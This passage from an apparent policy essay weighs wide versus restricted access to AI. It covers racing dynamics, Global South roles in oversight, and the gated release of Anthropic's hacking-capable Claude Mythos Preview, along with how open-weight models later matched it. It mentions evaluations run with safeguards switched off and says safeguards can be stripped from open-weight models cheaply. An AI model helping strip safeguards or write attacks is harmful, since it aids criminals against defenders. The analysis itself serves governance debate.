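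Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that we will never invent a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but he does not claim that AI is one. His remedies include far-reaching surveillance and much stronger global governance, and he acknowledges that a despot could abuse both. Someone worried about AI-enabled coups therefore has reason to fear those remedies, and the case for them depends on how likely a black ball is and whether milder measures would be enough.

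Defence is hardest in biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and most people in poor countries waited much longer. A delay of several months that helps against hackers would help much less against an engineered disease.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose limits on such capabilities in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. This part of the strategy mainly aims to keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They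 think rival powers share that interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

The Chinese government has given them some support. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reported that in October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The nuclear comparison is still weak in one respect, because enriching uranium remains difficult after eighty years, while an AI capability that only one company has may be downloadable within a year. Controls on AI therefore delay its spread more often than they prevent it, and Toner's question of how to use the extra time applies to them too.

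### More developers and more racing

Wider access could also create more competitors, who may skip safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no chance of disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

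In one version, each team knows only its own ability and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a team with ability *c* among *n* teams does best by choosing a safety level of *c*/*n*. The most able team wins. Its ability averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so its safety level averages 1/(*n* + 1).

| Number of teams | Winner's average safety level | Chance of disaster |
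|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so they are not forecasts. If ability ranged from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster would be 33% with two teams and 67% with five. But more teams mean more danger on both scales, and on the scale in the table the first rival adds most of it. Several companies were already competing at the frontier before the Delhi summit, so one more would add less danger than critics of wide access might expect.

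A new team also adds danger to the race only if it could win. Even Sarvam, the largest user of India's GPU pool, received far less compute than frontier developers use. A Ugandan group that adapts Google's Gemma to Luganda is not in the race. The objection therefore has little force against the Delhi proposals for compute. It would have more force if India or a group of countries built a frontier laboratory, which some might want in order to depend less on America and China.

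Access programmes could also encourage racing indirectly. American export packages and free Chinese weights compete for the same users, which gives each side a reason to release stronger models sooner. Oversight could suffer too, because a testing institute that can examine five developers before each release cannot examine fifty. Having fewer developers makes inspection easier only if their host governments require it.

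### Taking part in oversight

Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026), by the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha, argues for wider expertise. Nugraha says that only a few actors get early warning and can test new models, so other countries have to prepare "with less information and less time". Those countries also have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. The US executive order of June 2026 illustrates the gap, because it seeks early access for American agencies but offers nothing to Indonesia or Kenya.

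The computing needed to test a model can be inexpensive. AISI reports that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It makes ten attempts with each model, so an institute in Nairobi could repeat the exercise for $12 to $850 in computing per model. Expertise costs more, because specialists have to build the simulated network and interpret the results.

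Evaluators also need the developer's help to test a closed model with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with some safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. AISI adds that some kinds of safety research require access to the weights, so publishing them lets more people take part in oversight.

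The claim about expertise is therefore largely right, but it is a better argument for training people and sharing tests than for sharing GPUs. The proposed AI Safety Commons would be cheap and directly relevant. People in poorer countries can also find failures that American and British testers miss, such as weaker safeguards in Swahili or Telugu.

But expertise doesn't give a country authority over AI companies. Kenya belongs to an international network of government AI safety bodies, but it can't make an American company postpone a release. Chatham House thinks middle powers could get further by negotiating as a bloc, because AI companies want their trust as customers and also want to avoid a worldwide disruption. It also recommends response teams that can work across borders. Nugraha would like developing countries to run a shared early-warning system for banking, energy, telecommunications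 and public administration. The response teams and the warning system would mostly need salaries and agreements between agencies.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

These arguments had a practical test in April 2026. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. It decided not to release the model to the public, and on 7 April it opened a restricted preview for selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) also announced the preview.

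Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

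Other organisations had to wait for access. Britain's AISI tested the model in April, but several large American banks had access before European ones did, according to a Reuters report carried by Retail Banker International. McLeod (2026) reported in *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* that Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, applied for access that month. MyBroadband reported that most South African firms did not have access, and a security company's chief executive warned that they would have to defend themselves without tools that others had.

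On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*, which drew on the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight in Western Europe. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though the list may be incomplete.

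Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited staff, and users in Kampala benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows. But Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even a complete failure of its tax system would affect too few to reach 100 million. Programs written for one small country's government are the least likely to get attention from vendors or Anthropic.

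Reports conflict on when India gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that both government agencies and companies had secured access. Yet on 3 July Krishnan was still negotiating with American officials, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported, he named US export restrictions as a hurdle. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, got access only in early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Some Indian companies may have had access in June while the government waited.

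Access has its own risks. To check a program with Mythos, an agency has to send its code to an American company, which keeps the data for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Officials told reporters that CERT-In would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reported a stricter approach to banks.

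### How soon others caught up

The answer depends on whether the comparison includes models with safeguards.

| Time since 7 April | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| About three weeks | GPT-5.5, which completed the same simulated attack | General public, with safeguards |
| Two months | Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model | General public, with safeguards |
| Under four months | Kimi K3, which completed the attack in one of ten attempts | Anyone who could run the weights |
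| Seven months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5 in AISI's newer tests | Anyone who could run the weights |

The three-week figure is misleading. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (Willison, 2026) noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that this result came from AISI's undefended test network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some comparisons had used an earlier internal version of Mythos and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write attacks, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

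Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic called it a "Mythos-level model", according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity models with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Its safeguards limit what it will do in hacking and biology. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic added a filter after the export-control order to block attempts to write attacks.

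In July, open-weight models were still far behind the strongest models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far in arguing that free models were already useful enough for hacking to make restrictions on Mythos pointless.

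The argument was much stronger by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with better defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April were probably available for download in November. CERT-In got access to Mythos around the same time.

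Moonshot's removal of hacking data evidently did not prevent this. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which would make it hard to filter out.

### What the two sides can take from the episode

Supporters of restriction can point to seven months in which defenders had Mythos-level hacking abilities and people outside vetted organisations mostly did not. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, criminals could have looked for those flaws at the same time. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot's arrived in five months.

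It is less certain how much of that success came from the model. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations it examined reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But they were also spending much more on the search, using free credits from Anthropic. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better at writing attacks, and that its advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

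This is good news for those without access to Mythos. Krishnan said CERT-In had set up a "war room" with other AI models while it waited for access. The two reports differ on whether he meant that those models had 60–70% of Mythos's capability or could do 60–70% of the testing. Either way, lacking the best model was no reason to postpone the work. Anthropic itself says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them, which depends heavily on skilled people.

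Supporters of wider access can reply that an American company, and later the American government, decided who could use the seven months to prepare. In *Claude Mythos*, Marcelo Crespo, a Brazilian legal academic, welcomed Anthropic's restraint as a move towards oversight before large-scale deployment. But the public did not help choose the first partners, and a less careful company could have released the model at once. Countries outside the programme were less prepared for the same attackers in November.

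The evidence favours restricting access temporarily but including many more defenders. Extending Glasswing to poorer countries would not have been expensive. Split evenly among the roughly 200 partners, the $100 million in credits comes to $500,000 each. Giving the same amount to one national cyber agency in each of Africa's 54 countries would have cost $27 million. Anthropic would have had to vet the agencies, because some governments would probably have used the model to spy on opponents or attack neighbours. But it could have excluded those governments and still admitted many more countries than it did.

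### Applications, training compute and frontier capabilities

Much of the disagreement about wide access comes from treating different kinds of access as one thing.

| Access to | Example | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | Crop advice, court transcription | Little added danger from misuse, but a risk of dependence on one supplier |
| Training compute | A few hundred GPUs for universities and startups | More local expertise, with almost no effect on the race at the frontier |
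| Frontier capabilities | A model that can attack well-defended networks | Large benefits for defenders and large dangers from misuse |

The main safety questions for applications such as a chatbot for a Kenyan farmer are whether they give correct advice and what happens when the supplier fails. Bostrom's urn argument is not a reason to withhold such applications, and the limits proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues do not target them. Spreading applications does little for resilience unless organisations can switch suppliers, and little for oversight unless some users learn to test the systems.

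The Delhi proposals deal most directly with training compute. Someone could misuse a modest amount, for example to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but that takes so little compute that refusing a university 50 GPUs would not prevent it. The university could use the same GPUs to train people to evaluate models and build local defences. The operators of a shared pool should still check its users and ask questions about very large jobs. The balance of risks and benefits would change for a cluster of a hundred thousand chips, which could support a frontier developer.

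The case for limits is strongest for frontier capabilities, particularly in biology, where defence is slow. In hacking, limits have given defenders months to prepare, which helps most in countries able to use the time. By late November, Anthropic's successors to Mythos Preview were cheaper, and security teams could apply for access. A government without staff to run the tests or install the repairs would gain little from that access.
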